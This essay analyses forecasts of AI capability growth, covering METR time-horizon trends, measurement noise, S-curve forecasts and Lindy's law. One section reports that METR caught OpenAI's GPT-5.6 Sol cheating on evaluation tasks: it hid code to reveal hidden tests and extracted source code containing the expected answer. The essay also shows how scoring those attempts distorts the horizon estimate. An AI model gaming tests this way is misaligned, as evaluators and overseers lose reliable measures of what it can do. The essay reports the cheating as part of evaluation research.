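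At the start of 2026, Ajeya Cotra, who wrote the biological anchors report and has since joined METR, forecast the horizon AI models would reach by the end of the year. The best model then had a horizon of about five hours. As she recalls in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)* (Cotra, 2026), the long-run trend implied a little less than 20 hours by year-end. She raised her median to 24 hours because growth might have sped up, and gave an 80% chance that the figure would be below about 40. By early March, Opus 4.6 had a horizon of about 12 hours, and she thought her forecast was much too conservative. She had adjusted for faster growth, but not by enough.

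### Two claims about the change of technology

The objection to METR's trend line contains two claims, and the evidence supports the first much better than the second. The first claim, which was correct, is that a rate of improvement measured mostly on one kind of model need not hold for the next kind. The rate changed on three of Epoch AI's four measures, and forecasts for the following year based on the 2019–2025 slope were far too low.

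The other claim is that the line gave no good reason to expect growth to continue. The post's author said in the comments that there was no principled reason to expect the straight line to hold and some reason to expect that it would not. Later results count strongly against this claim. A forecaster who expected no further growth would have predicted one hour for February 2026, a twelfth of the actual figure. The pooled line underestimated the pace but still predicted nearly half of the doublings that occurred. The reader who had doubted the line in the discussion of METR's paper said that another year of the claimed trend would begin to be convincing. The horizon grew almost four times as much as that trend required.

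One reason for the faster growth is that reasoning models built on the old technology rather than replacing it, as carbon fibre replaced steel. Developers make a reasoning model by training a base model further, so it benefits from improvements in both the base model and the further training. A commenter on the post described this as a second way to make progress, which companies could pursue alongside the first. When a new method adds to an old one, the earlier growth rate can be a reasonable lower estimate for as long as the old method keeps improving.

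The extra speed may still be temporary. *METR Time Horizons*, a post from 2026, predicts that growth will slow in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning makes up a large share of spending on computing. Spending on reinforcement learning can grow much faster than the total only while it is a small share of it. Another commenter on the 2025 post suggested that training in long reasoning might bring only a one-time improvement, because developers could run out of useful problems whose answers a computer can check. Neither argument implies that growth will stop, but both are reasons not to extend the 89-day doubling time very far.

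### Too few long tasks

To measure a model's horizon, METR needs some tasks that the model can do and some that it cannot. As models improved, tasks they could not do became scarce. In 2025 the best models had horizons between one and four hours, and one critic counted only 14 tasks of that length in the original set. Claude 3.7 Sonnet solved none of the few tasks that take two to four hours, most of which were in cybersecurity, and this lowered its estimated horizon. With so few tasks, one or two extra successes can change the estimate a lot.

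The revised set has 31 tasks that take a person eight hours or more, but METR has measured human times for only five of them. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*, just five tasks in the whole set take 16 hours or more. METR therefore warns that time horizons above 16 hours are unreliable. In the spring of 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to reach that range, and METR gave its horizon only as "at least 16 hours".

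The estimate of 12 hours for Opus 4.6 has a 95% confidence interval of 5.3 to 66 hours, and Rein called the measurement "extremely noisy," Lee reports. Even the bottom of the interval is above the 3.2 hours predicted by the long-run trend. The interval for Claude 3.7 Sonnet is 32 to 106 minutes. If its true horizon was 106 minutes and that of Opus 4.6 was 5.3 hours, the doubling time was about 218 days, which matches the old trend. That would require the Sonnet estimate to be too low and the Opus estimate too high by those amounts, but METR has found that errors usually push all models' horizons in the same direction.

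The estimated task lengths are a more serious concern. Most of the longer tasks have no human timings, a point that one of the 2025 paper's main authors, in a note for METR on the limits of the method, credits to a colleague, Tom Cunningham. If the researchers consistently overestimated how long those tasks take, they also overestimated the acceleration in 2025. If the tasks that determine the horizon of Opus 4.6 take half as long as METR thinks, its horizon would be 6 hours, and the doubling time since Claude 3.7 Sonnet would be 134 days. The doubling time would be 207 days again only if the researchers had overestimated the lengths almost fourfold. Errors of that size are possible for individual tasks, but less likely for all of them together.

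The same note explains why the overall trend is more reliable than any single point on it. The tasks range in length from seconds to many hours, a factor of roughly 10,000, so even a large error at one end changes the slope over six years only slightly. Forecasters most want to know the rate over the past year or two, but a slope fitted to that period is more sensitive to such errors and depends on the least reliable measurements.

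### How METR scores cheating

Some models raise their scores by cheating. METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June and detected more cheating than in any other public model it had run in the same set-up. On one task, Sol's intermediate submissions contained concealed code that revealed information about the hidden tests. On another, Sol extracted source code that contained the expected answer.

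The estimate depended almost entirely on how METR treated these attempts. *OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol sets a coding record* (Buntz, 2026) gives the results.

| Treatment of cheating attempts | 50% time horizon |
|---|---|
| Count them as failures (METR's usual rule) | 11.3 hours |
| Leave them out | 71 hours (95% interval 13 to 11,400) |
| Count them as successes | over 270 hours |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. The lowest and highest are 4.6 doublings apart, which is more than a year of progress at one doubling every 89 days and about two and a half years at one every 207. Depending on the scoring rule, the same model could support a claim that growth had stalled or that it had sped up sharply. METR did conclude that Sol was not far beyond other leading models at software and research work. (OpenAI had the right to review and approve METR's summary before publication.)

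### Benchmark tasks and real work

A time horizon applies to the kind of task METR uses, which comes with clear instructions and needs no background knowledge. METR's researchers also tested models on problems from their own software. Outside contractors took 5 to 18 times longer to fix these problems than the people who maintained the code, and the models did about as well as the contractors' times would suggest. A one-hour task on the chart may therefore take someone who knows the project only a few minutes. Horizons also vary between fields. According to METR's note, they are about as long in mathematics as in software, but 40 to 100 times shorter for work that involves operating a computer by looking at its screen.

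The 2025 paper also rated the longer tasks for "messiness", meaning features such as having to act in real time or in an unfamiliar situation. Models did worse on messier tasks than the tasks' length alone would predict, but they improved at a similar pace on more and less messy tasks. None of the tasks scored above 8 out of 16 for messiness, while writing a good research paper would score between 9 and 15.

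*AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) updated METR's results in November 2026. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), which relays a report by MIT Technology Review, METR added much longer tasks and some that call for judgement. Some capabilities were still growing exponentially, but models were weaker at judgement than at coding. When METR asked them to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful. The models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments.

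OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete research tasks inside the company without help. From March to October 2026, the success rate rose from 23% to 46% on tasks that would take a person two to four hours, and from 13% to 35% on tasks of four to eight hours. Agents still failed more than half of the two-to-four-hour tasks in October, although METR had estimated several months earlier that Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours.

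*The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, a critique from November 2026, uses such figures to argue that METR's chart badly overstates what AI can do in practice and that the gap is growing. OpenAI's numbers clearly support the first point, but whether the gap is growing depends on the success rate. If we fit METR's logistic formula to the two success rates for each month, treating the tasks as about 2.8 and 5.7 hours long, the 50% horizon grows from about 50 minutes in March to about 2.2 hours in October. It doubles every five months, which is faster than METR's long-run trend but slower than its trend since 2024. The 80% horizon rises only from about 13 minutes to 16, because the agents improved proportionately more on long tasks than on short ones. These are rough figures from two points a month, and the 80% values lie well outside the range OpenAI reports. They suggest that the exponential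 trend in METR's chart also appears in real research work at a much lower level, but that it may not apply to jobs that need high reliability.

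## Forecasts that a trend is about to level off

Every exponential trend ends eventually, so a forecast that one will level off can be wrong only if it gives a date. In February 2026, three researchers at the University of Pennsylvania argued that AI time horizons might already be past the midpoint of an S-curve. By early March, METR had measured a time horizon far above the ceiling of their simplest curve.

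### The Wharton forecast

In *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026) fitted a single S-curve to METR's horizons for 15 leading models, ending with GPT-5.1 Codex Max from November 2025. They also built a two-part model, which multiplies a curve for base models by a curve for the extra ability that comes from reasoning, and tried three shapes for the two curves. The table compares the results with METR's exponential trend.

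| Curve | Average squared error |
|---|---|
| Single S-curve | 27 |
| Two-part model, S-curves | 204 |
| METR's exponential | 340 |
| Two-part model, flexible curves | 512 |
| Two-part model, exponentials | 2,875 |

The single S-curve has its midpoint on 6 June 2025. Ge and colleagues don't give its ceiling or a margin of error. But an S-curve reaches half its ceiling at its midpoint, and the best models at that time had horizons of a little under two hours, so the curve levels off at roughly three to four hours.

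The two-part model with S-curves predicts a later slowdown. Its midpoints are 21 November 2024 for base models and 6 June 2026 for reasoning, so the forecast stays close to METR's trend until about July 2026 and then flattens. Ge and colleagues suggest that base models improved exponentially until larger ones became too expensive, and that reasoning then kept overall growth going. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows exponentially at first, slows as each component passes its midpoint, and levels off after the last one. On this account, further growth needs another breakthrough as large as reasoning, and they leave it to experts in the field to judge whether one is coming.

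Anthropic released Claude Opus 4.6 four days before the date on the paper, and METR estimated the model's horizon at about 12 hours. By the time of that estimate, METR had revised its tasks and corrected its fitting, which together raised its estimate for GPT-5 from about 2.3 hours to 3. Raising the ceiling of the single S-curve by the same proportion brings it to only four or five hours, slightly below even the bottom of the wide confidence interval for Opus 4.6, which is 5.3 hours.

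The two-part forecast is harder to judge. It followed METR's long-run trend, which was too low by a factor of almost four in February 2026 and would have reached only about five hours by June. Each part can at most double after its midpoint, so the forecast levels off below 20 hours. METR could establish only that Claude Mythos Preview's horizon was at least 16 hours, so we don't know whether any model has passed the forecast's ceiling, but models got close to it much sooner than the forecast implied.

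The single S-curve's low error is weak evidence for its forecast. Ge and colleagues chose the curve to minimise squared error in the horizon itself, measured in minutes, while METR fitted its line to the logarithm of the horizon. Because early models had such short horizons, the S-curve could be wrong by enormous factors about the first five years and still have a low error. For example, predicting zero for GPT-4, whose horizon was 5.4 minutes, would add only about 2 to the average squared error.

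The fitting method also matters for the two-part models. The version with exponentials can reproduce a single exponential almost exactly if the reasoning part is close to zero, so the shape of the curve can't explain why its error is more than eight times that of METR's line.

METR's data also counted against forecasts that the trend was about to level off. At the midpoint of an S-curve, the percentage growth rate has fallen to half its original value. On METR's original tasks, growth had instead become faster, with a doubling time of 109 days for models released since 2024, compared with about seven months for the record since 2019.

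Ge and colleagues acknowledge most of these problems. They write that the comparison of errors is not fair, that they scored every curve on the same data they used to fit it, and that continued exponential growth is plausible. They say they aimed to show how fragile such forecasts are, and the failure of their own forecast supports that. The version for a 2026 machine-learning conference has a firmer title, *Position: AI Capabilities Are Not Increasing Exponentially*, but they still disclaim any rigorous forecast in the abstract.

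### Why early data do not fix a ceiling

Suppose a quantity would double every year without limits, but has a ceiling of 100. A forecaster measures it three times, two years apart, and calculates the ceiling from the three values. If the measurements are y₁, y₂ and y₃, and a, b and c stand for 1/y₁, 1/y₂ and 1/y₃, the ceiling K is given by

1/K = (ac − b²) / (a + c − 2b).

With perfect measurements the answer is always 100. The table shows what happens if only the last measurement is wrong, by 10%.

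| Measurements | Ceiling if the last is 10% too low | Ceiling if the last is 10% too high |
|---|---|---|
| 1.2, 4.8, 16.7 (all before the midpoint) | 46 | about 5,400 |
| 20, 50, 80 (on both sides of the midpoint) | 81 | 127 |

Before an S-curve reaches its midpoint, any estimate of its ceiling depends on the small gap between the data and a pure exponential, which ordinary noise can hide or double. A 10% error in one measurement can make the estimated ceiling more than fifty times too high, and a slightly larger error would leave the fit with no ceiling at all. Errors in METR's time horizons are far larger than 10%.

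This explains how people can fit S-curves to nearly the same data and disagree completely. In their original paper, METR's researchers also fitted an S-curve, and its midpoint was far in the future.

Both parts of the two-part model have the same weakness. The last AI model in the data without extended reasoning is the October 2024 version of Claude 3.5 Sonnet, released a month before the supposed midpoint for base models. After that, the curve for base models depends on how the two-part model divides later gains between its parts. The midpoint for reasoning falls more than six months after the data end.

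Whether growth looks exponential depends partly on the unit. The Effective Altruism Forum essay *general capability and capabilities generally have no good y* points out that AI progress looks like a shallow straight line on the Epoch Capabilities Index and a steep exponential in time horizons, and argues that these are essentially the same picture on different scales. A claim that progress will hit a ceiling is easier to test, because a new model that exceeds the supposed maximum on one of these scales also exceeds it on the other.

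### Solar power and birth rates

In Astral Codex Ten, Alexander lists the Wharton forecast first in a "Sigmoid Misidentification Hall Of Fame", followed by the solar power forecasts in the *World Energy Outlook*. The *Outlook* is the yearly report of the International Energy Agency, which advises governments on energy. (Alexander calls it the World Energy Organization.) He relies on a chart by A. E. Hoekstra that compares the forecasts in successive editions with what happened. Each edition forecast that new installations would level off or fall from the latest year's figure, but each time they kept growing.

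If installations grow by 25% a year and a forecaster assumes they will stay flat, the forecast for the fifth year will be about a third of the actual figure. A forecaster who makes the same assumption every year will repeat the error.

The agency's main scenarios describe what would follow from particular government policies and are not meant as predictions, so new subsidies can explain some of the shortfall. But it is hard to excuse the same error year after year, especially when panels kept getting cheaper, which gave buyers more reason to install them.

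Alexander's other example is the United Nations' projections for countries with falling birth rates. The UN repeatedly expected the decline to slow, but the decline continued at the same pace. He concedes that South Korea's birth rate may have flattened in 2025, while those of Colombia and Chile were still falling.

We can't work out how often such forecasts fail from a list of failures. Moore in 1975 and Carey in 2018 both correctly predicted slowdowns, and each had identified something that was running out, which was wasted space on the chip for Moore and money for Carey. The single S-curve for time horizons bends only because a bend fitted the recent points, and the calculation didn't include anything running out.

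### Lindy's law

Alexander advises modelling the process behind a trend if possible and otherwise using Lindy's law. He thinks modelling is only partly possible for AI. Forecasters know how data centres work and what they cost. They are less sure how long researchers will keep finding new ways to produce training data, and nobody really knows why larger models keep getting better or whether that might stop.

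He explains Lindy's law with geysers. A visitor who knows nothing about geysers reads on a sign that one last erupted 100,000 years ago. It would be a remarkable coincidence to arrive in the last hour of such a long wait, so an eruption in the next hour is very unlikely. If the last eruption had been ten minutes ago, another within the hour would be quite likely.

The same reasoning gives a formula. Let a be a trend's age and L its eventual lifespan. If we are looking at a random moment in its life, the fraction a/L is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 1. The trend lasts at least x more years only if a/L is no more than a/(a + x), so

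chance of lasting at least x more years = a / (a + x).

In a Pareto distribution, very long lifespans are rare but not negligible. Alexander dates the current era of AI from 2019, which made it seven years old in 2026. Under this distribution, the era has a 7/9 chance of lasting at least two more years and a 2/9 chance, or 22%, of ending sooner. The median forecast is another seven years.

Alexander also says that a trend will last that long "on average", which is a different claim. Under this formula the average remaining life is infinite, because a few trends last enormously long. A Pareto distribution with an average remaining life of seven years uses the square of the same fraction, so the chance that the trend ends within two years is 1 − (7/9)², or 40%. Anyone who accepts Lindy's law therefore still has to choose which version to use.

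Nothing shows that the lifespans of technological trends follow either version. Alexander admits that he doesn't know what a Pareto distribution means for AI. *Bathing Machines and the Lindy Effect* proposes testing the law by imagining a forecaster who updates the prediction every year. If a trend lasts 58 years, as the growth in passenger travel speed did, the forecaster would underestimate its lifespan for the first 29 years and overestimate it for the last 29. The errors balance only if people consult the rule equally often throughout a trend's life.

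People probably don't examine trends at random points in their lives. They start to discuss a trend once it has produced something impressive, which takes time. In the 1950s, forecasters were extending curves of travel speed just as airliners were about to stop getting faster. If people look only during the second half of a trend's life, the chance that a seven-year-old trend ends within two years is 44%, compared with 22% if they look at a random time. AI may be an exception, because people have been arguing about its progress more or less continuously since 2019.

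Some trends also use up what sustains them, so they become more likely to end the longer they last. For example, each year of growth in spending on the largest training runs brings it closer to the most that anyone can pay. Alexander could reply that this is a model of the process, which he prefers to Lindy's law anyway. That is a good reply, but it means the law is of little use in AI, where forecasters know something about budgets, chips and electricity.

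### When the trend began

The answer also depends heavily on the starting date. The next table applies Alexander's formula to several that are at least defensible.

| Start of the trend | Age in May 2026 | Chance of ending within two years |
|---|---|---|
| Modern deep learning, 2010 | 16 years | 11% |
| The transformer, the design behind today's language models, 2017 | 9 years | 18% |
| Alexander's "scaling era", 2019 | 7 years | 22% |
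| First reasoning model, September 2024 | 1.7 years | 55% |

The example of steel and carbon fibre raises the same problem. The trend's starting date depends on whether one regards reasoning models as a variant of the earlier technology, which puts it in 2019 or earlier, or as a new technology, which puts it in 2024. Choosing a row in this table therefore requires knowledge of the underlying process, which Lindy's law is supposed to make unnecessary.

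The last row matches Alexander's wording. He says the median time until a mysterious trend changes shape should be "the amount of time since the last change". On METR's chart, the slope changed when reasoning models arrived.

A change in the trend need not be a slowdown, however, and in 2024 growth sped up. A 55% chance that the pace changes by May 2028 includes faster growth, slower growth and a complete halt. To forecast a halt, it makes more sense to count from 2019, because growth has not stopped since then. A forecast that the present doubling time will continue is based on only the 1.7 years of growth at that pace.

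### Waiting for a new paradigm

Some people who doubt that AI will soon match human abilities argue that language models can't do it and that researchers will need a new paradigm, or basic method. In *New Paradigms Won't Save You*, published later in May 2026, Alexander accepts this for the sake of argument but disputes that human-level AI is therefore far off.

He again uses Lindy's law. The transformer was nine years old, so the median wait for an equally important discovery is another nine years. For a discovery as important as deep learning, the median wait is 16 years. The formula gives a one-in-four chance of a discovery within a third of the current age, which is three years for a new transformer and about five for a new deep learning. By his account, people who expect language models to be enough think human-level AI will arrive about that soon.

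Alexander expects little delay between the discovery and its use. ChatGPT came five years after the transformer, but developers spent most of that time building larger models, and they now have the computing power. If current methods stopped improving, he expects a few months of confusion while companies tried the many proposals they already had. Progress would then resume where language models had stopped, "going at the same rate".

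In *Misplaced panic over AI progress*, the cognitive scientist Gary Marcus argues that much of the recent advance probably came from combining language models with symbolic tools, such as programs that run and check code. He has long said that AI needs such a combination. If he is right, this change of method came without any visible pause in METR's trend. Marcus, however, concludes that the trend doesn't show language models can improve indefinitely by themselves. He also notes that nobody has data on time horizons at 95% or 99% success, so growth at those levels may be quite different.

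The weak point in Alexander's estimate is that the next big discovery may not be the one that human-level AI requires. If only half of such discoveries would lead to human-level AI, the one-in-four chance within three years falls to about one in eight. It falls further if human-level AI requires two such discoveries.

One widely discussed candidate is continual learning, the ability to keep learning after training without losing old knowledge. *Teaching AI to learn*, an article on the AI news site Transformer, explains that new training tends to overwrite what a neural network already knows. Researchers first observed this in small networks more than 35 years ago, and it still happens in large language models. Lindy's law, counted from that first observation, gives an 8% chance of a solution within three years, a third of the chance that Alexander gets by counting from 2017. Experts also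 disagree widely. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel doubted that anyone would solve the problem within the next few years, while Sholto Douglas, a researcher at Anthropic, predicted a satisfying solution in 2026.

Alexander's own list of landmark discoveries has a 43-year gap between the multi-layer perceptron, an early neural network, in 1967 and modern deep learning in 2010. In 1970, his formula would have given an even chance that the next landmark would come by 1973 and only a 7% chance that it would take until 2010 or later. The three later gaps on the list are seven, five and two years. Discoveries may be coming faster, as we would expect with so many more researchers, or recent advances may look larger because they are recent.

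Good ideas can also go unused for decades. According to Transformer's *Scaling works. These researchers are betting billions it isn't enough*, researchers had neural networks in the late 1950s, but by 1971 the field had largely turned to writing rules by hand. Alexander can answer that neural networks needed more computing power, which is no longer so scarce. The article also describes researchers who have left the leading AI companies to build alternatives, so work on a successor has begun before the old method has failed. That makes a forty-year gap less likely, though the alternatives may not work.

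There is also little reason to expect the same rate after a change of technology. Training compute grew faster once deep learning took over, and time horizons grew faster after reasoning models arrived. Growth sped up in both cases, so they are evidence against the way Alexander phrased his concern more than against the concern itself.

### Nails

A successor may also never come, however much people want the product. Brian Potter's book *The Origins of Efficiency* gives the example of nails, which once accounted for about half a percent of the American economy. A series of inventions, each with its own S-curve, cut their price by more than 90%. Then the inventions ran out, and nails have not become much cheaper to make since the middle of the twentieth century. Their price has risen slightly.

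A nail can't cost less than the metal in it. Once machines had made the rest of the work cheap, a better machine could save very little, just as more efficient coal plants could not make coal cheaper. Falling prices also reduced the reward for further invention, since a tenfold fall leaves far less money to save. AI is in the opposite position for now, because companies spend more on it every year and would gain more from the next advance than from the last. That gives people a reason to look for a successor, but it doesn't show that they will find one, and nail makers also had good reason to look while nails were expensive. A forecaster in 1950 would have learned more from steel's share of the cost of a nail than from the long record of falling prices.
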